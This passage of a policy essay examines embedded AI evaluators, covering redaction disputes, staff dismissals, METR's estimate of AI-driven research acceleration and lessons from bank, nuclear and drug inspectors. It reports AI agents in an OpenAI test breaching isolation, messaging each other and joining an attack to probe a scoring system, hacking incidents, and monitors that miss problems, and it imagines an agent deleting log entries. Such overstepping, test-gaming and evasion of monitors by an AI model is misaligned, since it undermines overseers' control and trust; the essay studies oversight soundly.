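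The agreement for METR's embedded team at Anthropic is much better. The parties fixed narrow categories for redaction in advance, so Anthropic cannot easily invent a reason to remove an embarrassing passage after reading it. METR can also complain publicly if it thinks Anthropic has stretched a category. The complaint would have to be vague, but it would still embarrass a company that has made outside scrutiny part of its public case for slowing down. This protection depends on METR's willingness to complain, and METR acknowledged after its four-company pilot that it had accepted some redactions partly to keep good working relationships.

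Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio still needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Transluce, as thezvi notes, cannot share results about models that exist only inside OpenAI, even though the dangers of internal use are one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators.

Apollo's terms fall in between. OpenAI can remove the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also list the questions it could not assess. The attestation rule for what employees say is unusual.

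Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week in June. If the logs confirm this, Apollo can report it, subject to redaction. If Apollo has no such logs, it can ask OpenAI for an attestation. OpenAI may confirm the gap or decline. If it declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule is sensible because employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours, and an evaluator should look for better evidence before publishing what one of them said. But if only three people knew about the monitor, OpenAI may work out from the request who talked. Apollo would then have to choose between publishing the finding and protecting the engineer.

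Apollo showed in early December that it could criticise its host before finishing the work. Alex Meinke, its head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI was not giving the evaluators the access it had promised and was treating part of one model's training as the whole scope of the assessment. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and was trying to influence decisions while talks were still open. He said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, with its transcripts and monitors, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae notes that neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused. The public learned of the disagreement, which is useful, but could not tell who was right.

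### The redactions of November 2026

METR's report of 5 November on the pace of Anthropic's research was the first serious test of whether a company would let evaluators publish what they learned from its most sensitive data. METR gave Anthropic a full version of about 100 pages. According to a statement quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative." METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and did so.

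Besides figures, Anthropic redacted METR's detailed description of the data it had seen, which METR replaced with a summary. thezvi also reports that Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, meaning anything that might stop progress from speeding up further. METR said that it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but that its understanding had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Another expert might therefore have interpreted the same evidence differently, but nobody outside the two organisations can examine it. METR told the Associated Press, KSL's source, that the redactions also limited how it could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

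According to METR's summary, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. METR said that the public would find it hard to judge the evidence, compare it with other sources or reach its own conclusions, and would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal for such important questions. To reduce the problem, METR included a table of the key evidence that it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

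Anthropic said it made the cuts to avoid helping other developers advance. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish added that helping them would worsen the risks that worry METR. He called this a tradeoff and thought Anthropic had made the right call, though the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

That argument is strong for evidence about how Anthropic sped up its research. A chart showing which training technique saved the most computing power would help competitors, including any that take safety less seriously. The argument is weaker for evidence about how much faster the research has become, because a more precise estimate would be of little use to a rival. Sometimes the two kinds of evidence are hard to separate, as when an estimate relies on the size of successive training runs, but the public cannot tell from the redacted report how often that happened. Anthropic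 was also preparing to go public at the time, which gave it commercial reasons to care about what the report revealed.

There is some evidence that Anthropic was not using the redactions to hide bad news. On the same day, METR published its finding that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, and Anthropic had invited METR to do the research. A company that wanted only a favourable review would probably have tried harder to keep that finding out. But either an honest or a self-serving company could redact a great deal without changing the main conclusion, so METR's freedom to publish its conclusions does not prove that every redaction was necessary.

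Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November report. The report might have been somewhat fuller under the embedded team's terms, which allow Anthropic to redact only agreed categories of information. But details of training and computing power are trade secrets under almost any definition, so Anthropic might still have withheld much of the missing evidence. The embedded team's terms have not yet been tested in a comparable way.

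Some of the evidence probably should stay secret, so better rules on redaction cannot entirely solve the problem. In those cases the best remedy is a second reader. METR had filled this role for Anthropic's sabotage reports before the November report. In March 2026, for example, METR (2026) read the unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, including their scope. Another evaluator or a government body could do the same for METR's own report, reading all 100 pages under the same confidentiality rules and then stating whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions and whether the cuts seem justified. thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. That would work without the company's consent, but a congressional committee is a risky place to keep trade secrets. A second evaluator would be safer and could probably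 start sooner, if Anthropic agreed.

### Whether employees can talk

A good publication agreement does little good if employees are afraid to talk to the evaluators. This became a practical concern at OpenAI in October 2026, when the company dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety and alignment. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

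The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about the internal designs of its models to an outside safety researcher. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with the researcher. A week later, OpenAI called all three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

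In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the letter the three published, he took care to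 remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

OpenAI disputes their account. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* carries a statement from its research leaders. They said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes. They also agreed with the letter that developers must preserve the ability to monitor their models. OpenAI has not said publicly what information it thinks the researchers mishandled.

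Outsiders cannot settle this dispute on the evidence available. Both someone leaking a secret and a careful person discussing a sensitive subject would have good reason to use disappearing messages. OpenAI may also be unable to describe a leaked model design publicly without leaking it further. However, the three say that it never gave them a written explanation either, which it could have done without telling competitors anything.

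The disagreement also concerns information that evaluators may badly need. The three say they had raised concerns inside OpenAI about possible new architectures that could make its models more capable but harder to understand or control. An evaluator checking whether OpenAI can monitor its models would want to know about those designs if the three are right about the risk. But if OpenAI is right about the leak, it would especially not want an employee to discuss the same designs on a private phone. An employee cannot safely decide alone whether the evaluator's need for the information or OpenAI's need for secrecy should take priority.

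OpenAI could make that decision easier by publishing a clear rule for its staff. In it, the company could name the channels where staff may speak freely to the embedded assessors, list the few subjects that need approval first, and promise that nobody will lose their job for a good-faith mistake in those channels. Anthropic has done part of this by encouraging employees to share information with METR, except for a short list of excluded categories. With such a rule, an OpenAI employee who shared secrets in a private chat would have a much weaker excuse, and the company would find it harder to punish someone for an ordinary conversation with an assessor.

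## What evaluators working inside have found

METR twice examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own AI research in 2026. In the spring it worked remotely, from documents and answers that Anthropic sent. From August to October it had much deeper access to the company's data and staff. These two reviews are the closest thing so far to a direct comparison of outside and inside work, although much besides the access changed between them.

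The speed of this research matters for safety because models that help build their successors could become dangerous sooner than anyone has prepared for. Outsiders cannot measure that speed by testing a released model, since the test shows what the company achieved but not how the company achieved it or how soon the next model will come.

### A survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. It treated AI research as an early warning for the other fields. The company reasoned that if the model could not do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the risk from automated research was low for now. Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so they could no longer show that it was incapable, and Anthropic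 relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

METR began its review on 6 March and still had the documents from its earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage report. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic added some results of its monitoring for signs of faster research, another internal review, the survey questions, and details of how it had followed up with respondents. In correspondence, Anthropic also gave examples of mistakes that Opus 4.6 makes.

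The survey questions were probably the most revealing of these. The most important question asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% had to choose the same answer, so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was very low. The survey also told staff that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and the table containing the question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might have nudged people towards reassuring answers.

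Five of the 16 participants nevertheless gave a less reassuring answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It explained that the five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But when METR asked for details, it learned that one of them had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was that 15 people thought the chance was below 50% and one had not said. METR (2026) listed this miscount as a significant issue in its original review, then wrote an updated version that assumed Anthropic would correct the text. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

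METR could have raised its broadest objection without seeing confidential material. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation of research, but METR argued that research could speed up dangerously well before that point. Progress might still become massively faster if people only chose the direction and models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results.

METR, reviewing remotely, concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim. METR agreed with the claim anyway, because its own tests of Opus 4.6 and several months of public use had produced no sign that the model could automate research in a dangerous field. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed. It could make a stronger argument than Anthropic's only because the model was already public. Remote reviewers would have no evidence from public use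 for a model that Anthropic used only internally.

The review also shows why even a well-worded survey is a poor way to answer this question. METR had earlier run a randomised trial of AI's effect on software developers, and the results made it doubt that people can judge how much AI helps them. METR (2026) ran its own survey that spring and still regarded such surveys as "a flawed but useful complement" to other evidence, because they are cheap and can cover questions that would otherwise be intractable. For Anthropic, METR recommended adding more objective measures, such as trends in algorithmic efficiency (how much computing power it takes to reach a given level of ability) and spending on the resources research requires.

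Outsiders without METR's access did not know enough to criticise the questions. When Anthropic published survey results about its later Mythos model, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had to ask what the question was and how long people had spent answering it. Anthropic also had trouble publicly supporting its account of why Mythos Preview, an early version of that model, was so much stronger than its predecessors. In a passage quoted in Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the company attributed the gains it could identify to human researchers, whom it had interviewed to confirm that AI had given them no significant help. It called the interviews its most direct evidence but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly".

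### Eleven weeks of internal data

METR's second assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October, and METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. This time it could try to measure the acceleration itself rather than judge someone else's argument.

According to the data summary thezvi quotes, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with sample tasks and how much the agents had spent on them. It also saw the history of Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency, the computing power used for training, the number of staff, the volume of code they produced, and what the company spent on running AI agents. The data included both kinds of measure that METR had recommended in May. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. The agreed scope of the interviews was wide but excluded particularly sensitive topics.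 Anthropic supplied internal surveys and documents about research that AI had done on its own. The summary does not mention a right to search employees' messages.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The best public evidence is Anthropic's index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR equates this to the past year's benchmark progress roughly matching that of the two years up to October 2025.

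Access to unreleased models made a difference here. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's figure was 1.9, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that it was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to the Indian Express. The difference between the two figures is small compared with the uncertainty in either. However, thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Mythos had been a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. That argument is much harder to defend now that the unreleased models have continued the faster trend.

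METR also compared the figures for training compute and was confident that the acceleration had not come from Anthropic increasing its compute faster. That was the most obvious explanation, since AI models generally improve as developers use more computing power to train them. An outsider could hardly have checked this, because Anthropic keeps details of its training compute secret.

METR was much less sure how much of the acceleration came from AI. Infobae reports an estimate of about 80%, which METR called very uncertain. If the overall pace doubled, that estimate implies that AI alone raised it to roughly 1.8 times the old pace. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. METR found that the interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace, but they did not show that it had.

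Employees again reported extreme productivity gains. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. For example, a researcher might spend half the week coding and the other half in meetings and waiting for experiments. If AI made the coding 12 times as fast, the same work would still take about 54% of the week, so the researcher would be less than twice as productive overall.

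ETV Bharat reports that staff told METR AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, though some described "signs of life" that important autonomous work could come soon. Anthropic's own automation index shows a similar pattern. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains that Claude "leads" a task when it can do most of it from a general instruction, under human oversight. By August, Claude led 26% of the company's measured AI research work, up from below 1% in February, but it was not fully autonomous in any measured area.

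METR said its estimate of the acceleration might be too high because the index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which makes any later rate look fast. The estimate might also be too low because some growth rates had recently risen further, and because the index had sometimes understated the models' practical effects, as uncutnews.ch reports in its German version of METR's text. Team members disagreed, although most of those who worked on the project came to believe the twofold estimate.

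thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Evaluators who arrive sceptical and change their minds are more persuasive than ones who find what they were looking for, so this counts somewhat in favour of the result. It would count for more if METR had been free to choose all its own data.

### What the deeper access added

In May METR could show that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, but it had no good estimate of its own. By November it had one, along with figures that ruled out one rival explanation. It had also spoken to the people doing the research and could compare the company's public account with a much fuller set of facts.

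The closest match to the May review is another document that METR published on 5 November. METR lists it as a review of the automated R&D section of Anthropic's August risk report, the same section it had reviewed in the February report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. In the November review, METR found that the public report understated the acceleration.

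This does not prove that Anthropic's sentence was false. Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI, while METR's estimate of a doubling compares recent progress on benchmarks with earlier progress. METR's estimate is also for October, two months later.

METR's estimate may have consequences under Anthropic's safety policy, which includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. After reading her colleagues' report and the policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company appeared to have crossed that threshold already, thezvi reports. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy, according to ETV Bharat. A remote reviewer could not have started this debate from the February survey, because it covered whether a model could replace a researcher, not how much faster the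 research had become.

Access does not explain the whole difference, because what METR was measuring had also changed. In the spring METR was reviewing a case about Opus 4.6, and by October Anthropic's staff were working with several generations of stronger models. The same remote review, repeated in October, might well have found clearer signs of acceleration. Anthropic's own documentation for Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, put the speedup at 1.5 times or more. Someone who read only Anthropic's publications would therefore have known that research was accelerating, but would have had to take the company's word for it and would have known less about the causes.

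METR also had more people to ask. It worked most closely with two researchers who, it believed, knew more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring the acceleration. Both met METR frequently, and collected data and ran analyses for it. The assessment was longer than the May review, and METR was probably better able to staff it, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. Separating the effect of access from these other differences would require two teams of similar skill to study the same company in the same month, one with the deeper access and one without, and nobody has tried this.

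The comparison is even weaker evidence about the value of being in the building, because the assessment was not part of Anthropic's embedded evaluator programme and it is unclear how much of it METR's staff did on the premises. Anthropic announced METR's embedded team only two weeks before the assessment ended, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic could have sent most of the benchmark scores and spending figures over a secure connection and held the frequent meetings remotely.

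METR also lacked an employee's freedom to look around. "Our pipeline of information was relatively narrow," METR wrote in a passage quoted by The Indian Express, and Anthropic refused a small number of its requests. Relying on two helpful experts saves an evaluator a great deal of time, but it also makes them its main source of information. If they misunderstood a dataset, METR might have repeated the mistake. Nothing suggests that they misled anyone, and the result was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown. But to verify the figures strictly, an evaluator would have to recalculate a sample of them from the original training records.

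### Incidents and their records

An evaluator investigating an incident needs to find out what happened on particular days and can check the company's account against logs. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident involving its models. The company found it while assembling material for METR, after its own earlier scan had missed it.

Anthropic, not METR, found this incident when it searched its records again because an outsider was going to read them. Nobody had to be onsite for it to do so. METR's question about chain-of-thought training had a similar effect in 2025. This effect is valuable, but it depends on the company reporting what it finds. The first scan missed one incident, so the second may have missed others, and four is best read as a minimum.

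Monitors are likely to miss some problems because of the volume of material they cover. Business Today reports that Anthropic analysed more than 1 billion decisions by its research and engineering agents in August 2026. A monitor that checks actions before they happen blocked about one in 47,000 decisions, or more than 20,000 in total. Another system reviewed transcripts afterwards and flagged one or two in every thousand, and about 50 high-priority cases a week reached human reviewers. An outside team could read all 50, but to find what the monitors had missed, it would have to search the far larger number of unflagged transcripts.

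Embedded testers found previously unknown weaknesses in the internal monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so an evaluator who starts from a company's alerts is working from an incomplete list.

The inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face, which METR published on 26 August, contains the most detailed findings that outsiders have yet made about AI agents misbehaving inside a developer. It had the advantage of examining a known event with known dates. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents in its test isolated from one another, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Another team with the same logs could check these counts.

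METR also tried to establish the agents' motive. It concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring system worked, and were less interested in stealing the answers. This is harder to verify because the evidence is largely the agents' own written reasoning.

METR described the investigation as "brief" in the title of its report. The investigators spent most of their six days at OpenAI reconstructing a single week of the agents' behaviour. This work could reveal a lot about what the agents did, but much less about which part of their training made them willing to do it or whether OpenAI's next model would do the same.

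## Evidence from banks, nuclear plants and drug factories

Evaluators have worked inside AI developers for only a few months, which is too short to show what a permanent team achieves. Governments have kept inspectors inside banks and nuclear plants for decades, and drug regulators learned during the Covid-19 pandemic how much they could do with almost no visits. These industries don't provide a clean comparison between onsite inspectors and equally well-informed remote ones, but their records help show when inspection changes a company's behaviour and why onsite inspectors did not prevent some serious failures.

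### Examiners in banks

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, assign each of the largest American banks its own team of examiners. Many of these examiners have worked in the bank's offices. They read internal risk reports, meet managers regularly and choose subjects, such as trading controls, to examine more closely. When they find a weakness, they can issue a formal finding that the bank has to address. If it doesn't, the agency can restrict its business, fine it or remove its executives. In *The Case For Strong, Effective Banking Supervision*, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2025) describes verifying that banks operate soundly as one of the supervisors' statutory duties.

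The best evidence that examination changes behaviour comes from the 1980s, when the government ordered a regional supervisor of savings and loan institutions, or thrifts, to move from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. Most of its examiners refused to go. Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left* reports that 37 of the 48 people in the supervision department left and that most of the other 11 were low-level administrators. Two field agents remained to watch almost 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles.

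Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, found that after their district lost examiners, the thrifts made riskier loans, grew faster, relied more on low-quality capital and became more likely to fail. The failures also cost more, partly because supervisors took longer to close insolvent institutions. An earlier version of the paper compared these thrifts with others in districts that had the same rules but had kept their examiners, and found that the unsupervised thrifts took much more risk. Similar institutions that answered to a different supervisor showed none of these patterns, which suggests that the local economy was not the cause.

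In 1986 the national regulator sent 250 examiners and supervisors from other districts to the region for six weeks, and the extra risk-taking stopped. This makes it more plausible that a lack of examiners had caused the risk-taking.

The study supports examination more than it supports stationing examiners on site. Thrift examiners visited only periodically, and the move removed nearly all of them at once, a far bigger change than sending a resident team home with good remote access. The move also weakened the supervisor's ability to close failing thrifts, so the results cannot separate the effect of examination from the effect of that power.

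Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, studied a smaller difference in supervision by matching top-ranked banks, which receive more supervisory attention, with comparable banks that receive less. The closely supervised banks held less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less in downturns, but did not grow more slowly or earn less. This might reassure AI developers, though a bank's profits are a poor guide to how much an evaluator's questions would slow a training run.

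If examination works on developers as it did on thrifts, much of its benefit will not appear in published findings, because companies will have avoided the risks beforehand. Anthropic found a fourth hacking incident while preparing material for METR, which is a small example of this effect. But Anthropic would face an embarrassing report if it ignored METR, whereas a thrift that ignored its examiner could lose its business.

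### Seeing a problem and acting on it

In 2012, traders in the London branch of JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, which are bets on whether borrowers will repay their debts. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had about 65 examiners at the bank at the time. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left details of the trades out of its routine reports and had answered the OCC's questions with vague assurances. It also found that the OCC had not followed up when the office repeatedly exceeded its own risk limits. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that the New York Fed had planned examinations of the same office years earlier but never carried them out. The examiners therefore missed some of the problem because the bank hid it and some because they did not follow up on information they already had.

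Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day. Examiners had already found many problems there, and 31 supervisory findings were still open, about three times as many as at its peers. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that supervisors did not fully appreciate how serious the bank's weaknesses were as it grew, and did not act quickly enough to make it fix the ones they found. Putting more examiners in the bank would have done little about the slow enforcement.

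In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014) reports that he found some supervisory staff had offices inside major banks but lacked the initiative to act on what they saw there, and many were reluctant to press the banks to change. Examiners told him it was demoralising when a bank complained about them and their own managers did not back them.

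According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), managers at the New York Fed insisted on consensus and put findings through so many layers of review that it weakened them. Examiners feared making mistakes or contradicting superiors. One supervisor described his experience as "regulatory capture", the usual term for a company winning over its regulators. Examiners also needed the bankers' goodwill to get information. Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump* quotes the belief among in-house examiners that "a non-confrontational style will enhance that process."

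Beim relied on interviews at one institution, after a crisis that had embarrassed it, so he could not measure how much of the deference came from working in the banks' offices. The managers who weakened the findings worked at the Fed, so a remote examiner with the same managers would have had similar trouble, although an examiner who doesn't work alongside the bankers may find it easier to upset them.

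Supervisors also neglected some work simply because the crisis kept them busy. In a 2010 operations review of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the reviewers praised its handling of the crisis but found that it had deferred important parts of the supervision of individual banks to do so. An outside team at an AI developer could easily have the same problem. If a serious incident took up all six of METR's people at Anthropic for two months, nobody would do the routine checks.

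METR's team depends on goodwill even more than the bank examiners did, because it cannot compel anyone to hand over documents. Its protection has to come from METR's managers, who need to support the team when Anthropic complains, and from its right to publish. Bank examiners mostly cannot publish their reports and ratings, which are confidential by law, so a bank's customers usually do not learn about a bad examination until the bank has failed. The public may therefore hear more about Anthropic's weaknesses than about a large bank's.

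### Inspectors who live near the reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has placed its own staff at power plants since a trial in 1974, according to its *Resident Inspector Program*. It now keeps at least two resident inspectors at every operating reactor. In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), NRC staff say that residents observe plants daily, respond quickly to events and help detect problems early. The NRC also says they contribute directly to plant safety. This is plausible, but every operating US reactor has residents, so there are no US plants without them for comparison.

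The NRC has long worried that resident inspectors might grow too close to the plants. They typically live in the surrounding communities, so the agency discourages them from social activities that involve plant employees and requires them to disclose existing relationships (NRC, 2022). It also limits how many years they can stay at one plant. The limit was originally five years, and NRC (1997) said this appeared to have helped inspectors remain objective, though the agency was already preparing to try seven.

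Commissioner Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, called resident inspectors the agency's "eyes and ears" but said the rotation rule made their posts hard to fill because they had to move house at least every seven years. In September 2025 the Commission extended the limit to ten years because of the staffing shortage, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025). Seven resident offices fell below 90% staffing that year, according to the NRC's self-assessment. The Commission told staff to assess how this and other changes affect recruitment and retention, but did not ask them to check whether inspectors become less objective in their eighth or ninth year.

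The agency has cheaper ways of keeping residents independent. NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026), its manual for certain nuclear fuel factories, requires each resident to spend at least a week a year inspecting another site. Residents should also spend at least 50 hours a year inspecting late at night, at weekends or on holidays, and avoid any pattern that factory staff could predict. Residents can therefore still make surprise inspections even though they are based onsite.

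None of this prevented the resident programme's most serious failure, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers there found a pineapple-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked from cracked tubes in the lid, and the acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, not designed to hold the pressure, was keeping the coolant in. The corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years. Based on the state of the lid that February, the NRC estimated that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the lid failed.

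GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by the auditing arm of Congress, found that the NRC's resident inspectors knew about acid deposits on the lid and air monitors clogged with the same substance, both signs of the damage. They did not realise that these could indicate something serious, so they did not fully report them to NRC colleagues, some of whom might have recognised the danger. The NRC also rated the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, as a good performer throughout the years in which the lid was probably corroding, so it sent fewer inspectors and asked fewer questions.

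Even a full report might not have led the NRC to act. NRC officials told GAO that the agency would have acted only if it had considered the signs a significant safety concern. An NRC task force later concluded that the damage was preventable and identified three causes, including the agency's failure to combine the information it already had, according to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, an Energy Department summary.

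The NRC then hesitated to use its power. After inspections at another plant revealed dangerous cracks, it asked the owners of similar reactors in August 2001 to inspect theirs by the end of the year, which required a shutdown. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when it had planned to refuel. The NRC drafted an order to close the plant by December, but then compromised on mid-February. Its own estimate of the risk exceeded the level it generally accepted, and GAO's consultants thought even this estimate was too low. In its 28-year history, the agency had ordered only one operating plant to shut down, after finding control room staff asleep.

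An evaluator at an AI company could easily repeat the inspectors' mistake. Suppose a generalist notices short gaps in an agent's logs every night and assumes they come from routine maintenance. A specialist in monitoring might suspect that the agent is deleting entries. But the generalist may not be allowed to describe the logs to the specialist, because METR separates its embedded team from its other staff. METR should put the necessary specialists on the team or agree in advance on a way to consult them.

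Placing specialists where they are useful is hard. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, a former NRC instructor recalls that the agency was training a new recruit with 30 years' experience of one type of reactor to work on the other. He also cites a survey in which 19% of respondents did not feel that the agency properly considered expertise and background when it assigned resident inspectors.

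Developers could adopt the NRC's rotation rule, but it would conflict with secrecy. An inspector who moves between nuclear plants usually knows little that would help a competitor, while one who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI could bring knowledge of an unreleased model's design. METR could instead rotate people between the embedded team and its own research, but it would soon run out of people. Press accounts of its agreement with Anthropic mention no limit on how long an evaluator may stay.

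The NRC is now reducing inspection while keeping its resident inspectors. Its baseline programme took about 2,012 hours a year at a typical two-reactor site. In February 2026, NRC staff proposed changes that, with earlier ones, would cut direct inspection hours by 38%. They pointed out that events that could have led to a serious accident had fallen by about 60% in 25 years and emergency shutdowns had roughly halved. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that the Commission approved the cuts with some changes.

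A good safety record doesn't clearly justify less inspection, because the inspections may have helped produce it. Barr has observed that periods of calm in finance repeatedly lead to weaker supervision, often with dire consequences.

The NRC's revisions also show roughly which work an experienced inspectorate will do remotely. Morgan Lewis reports that inspectors will do one of the radiation protection reviews remotely because it relies on documents and data checks. Inspectors who observe daily operations and respond to events will stay at the plant. Most of what an evaluator examines at an AI company is closer to documents and data than to pumps and valves, so dividing the work as the NRC does would mean more remote work and fewer resident inspectors than at a power plant.

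### Drug factories during the pandemic

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects factories around the world that make medicines for Americans. It has a legal right to inspect them and publishes detailed rules for keeping them clean and well run. In March 2020 it stopped most of its inspections because of the pandemic. Between then and October it inspected only three foreign drug factories, compared with more than 600 in the same months of each of the previous two years.

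The FDA could still demand a drug maker's records in place of an inspection. It also used reports from European regulators whose standards it had recognised, and tested samples of imported drugs. In 2021 it set out a procedure for remote interactive evaluations, in which inspectors watch live video of a factory and question its staff. The agency did not count these as inspections, and companies could decline them.

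Video and requested records show what a company decides to film or send. In late 2022, FDA inspectors visited a factory owned by the Indian company Intas Pharmaceuticals and found bags full of shredded and torn quality records. An employee had poured acid on some of them, and no records request would have produced those bags. The equivalent at an AI company is a deleted log or message. An evaluator is more likely to find evidence of the deletion in backups than in discarded paper, but needs permission to search them.

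Drug inspectors have used surprise visits for longer than they have worked remotely, but the evidence that surprise helps is fairly thin. The FDA usually arrives unannounced at American factories but has often given foreign ones weeks of warning. In a pilot in India from 2014 to 2015, its inspectors gave little or no notice, and the journalist Katherine Eban reported that the share of inspections with the most serious outcome rose by almost 60%. However, the FDA did not choose factories for surprise visits at random, and it was already scrutinizing Indian manufacturers more closely in those years. In 2025, when the agency announced more surprise visits abroad, it said that it already found serious deficiencies more than twice as often at foreign factories as at American ones, despite the warnings. That comparison is between different factories, so it cannot show how much the foreign ones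 hid because they were warned.

An embedded evaluator's ability to surprise a developer depends on its access permissions. METR's team at Anthropic can presumably open many internal records without telling anyone beforehand, so each search is like a small unannounced inspection. However, Anthropic owns the laptops the team uses and could monitor what it looks at. Apollo Research is less able to surprise OpenAI because its access is limited.

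### Where the bank comparison breaks down

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners. The comparison holds for access to information, since both can read internal records that the public never sees.

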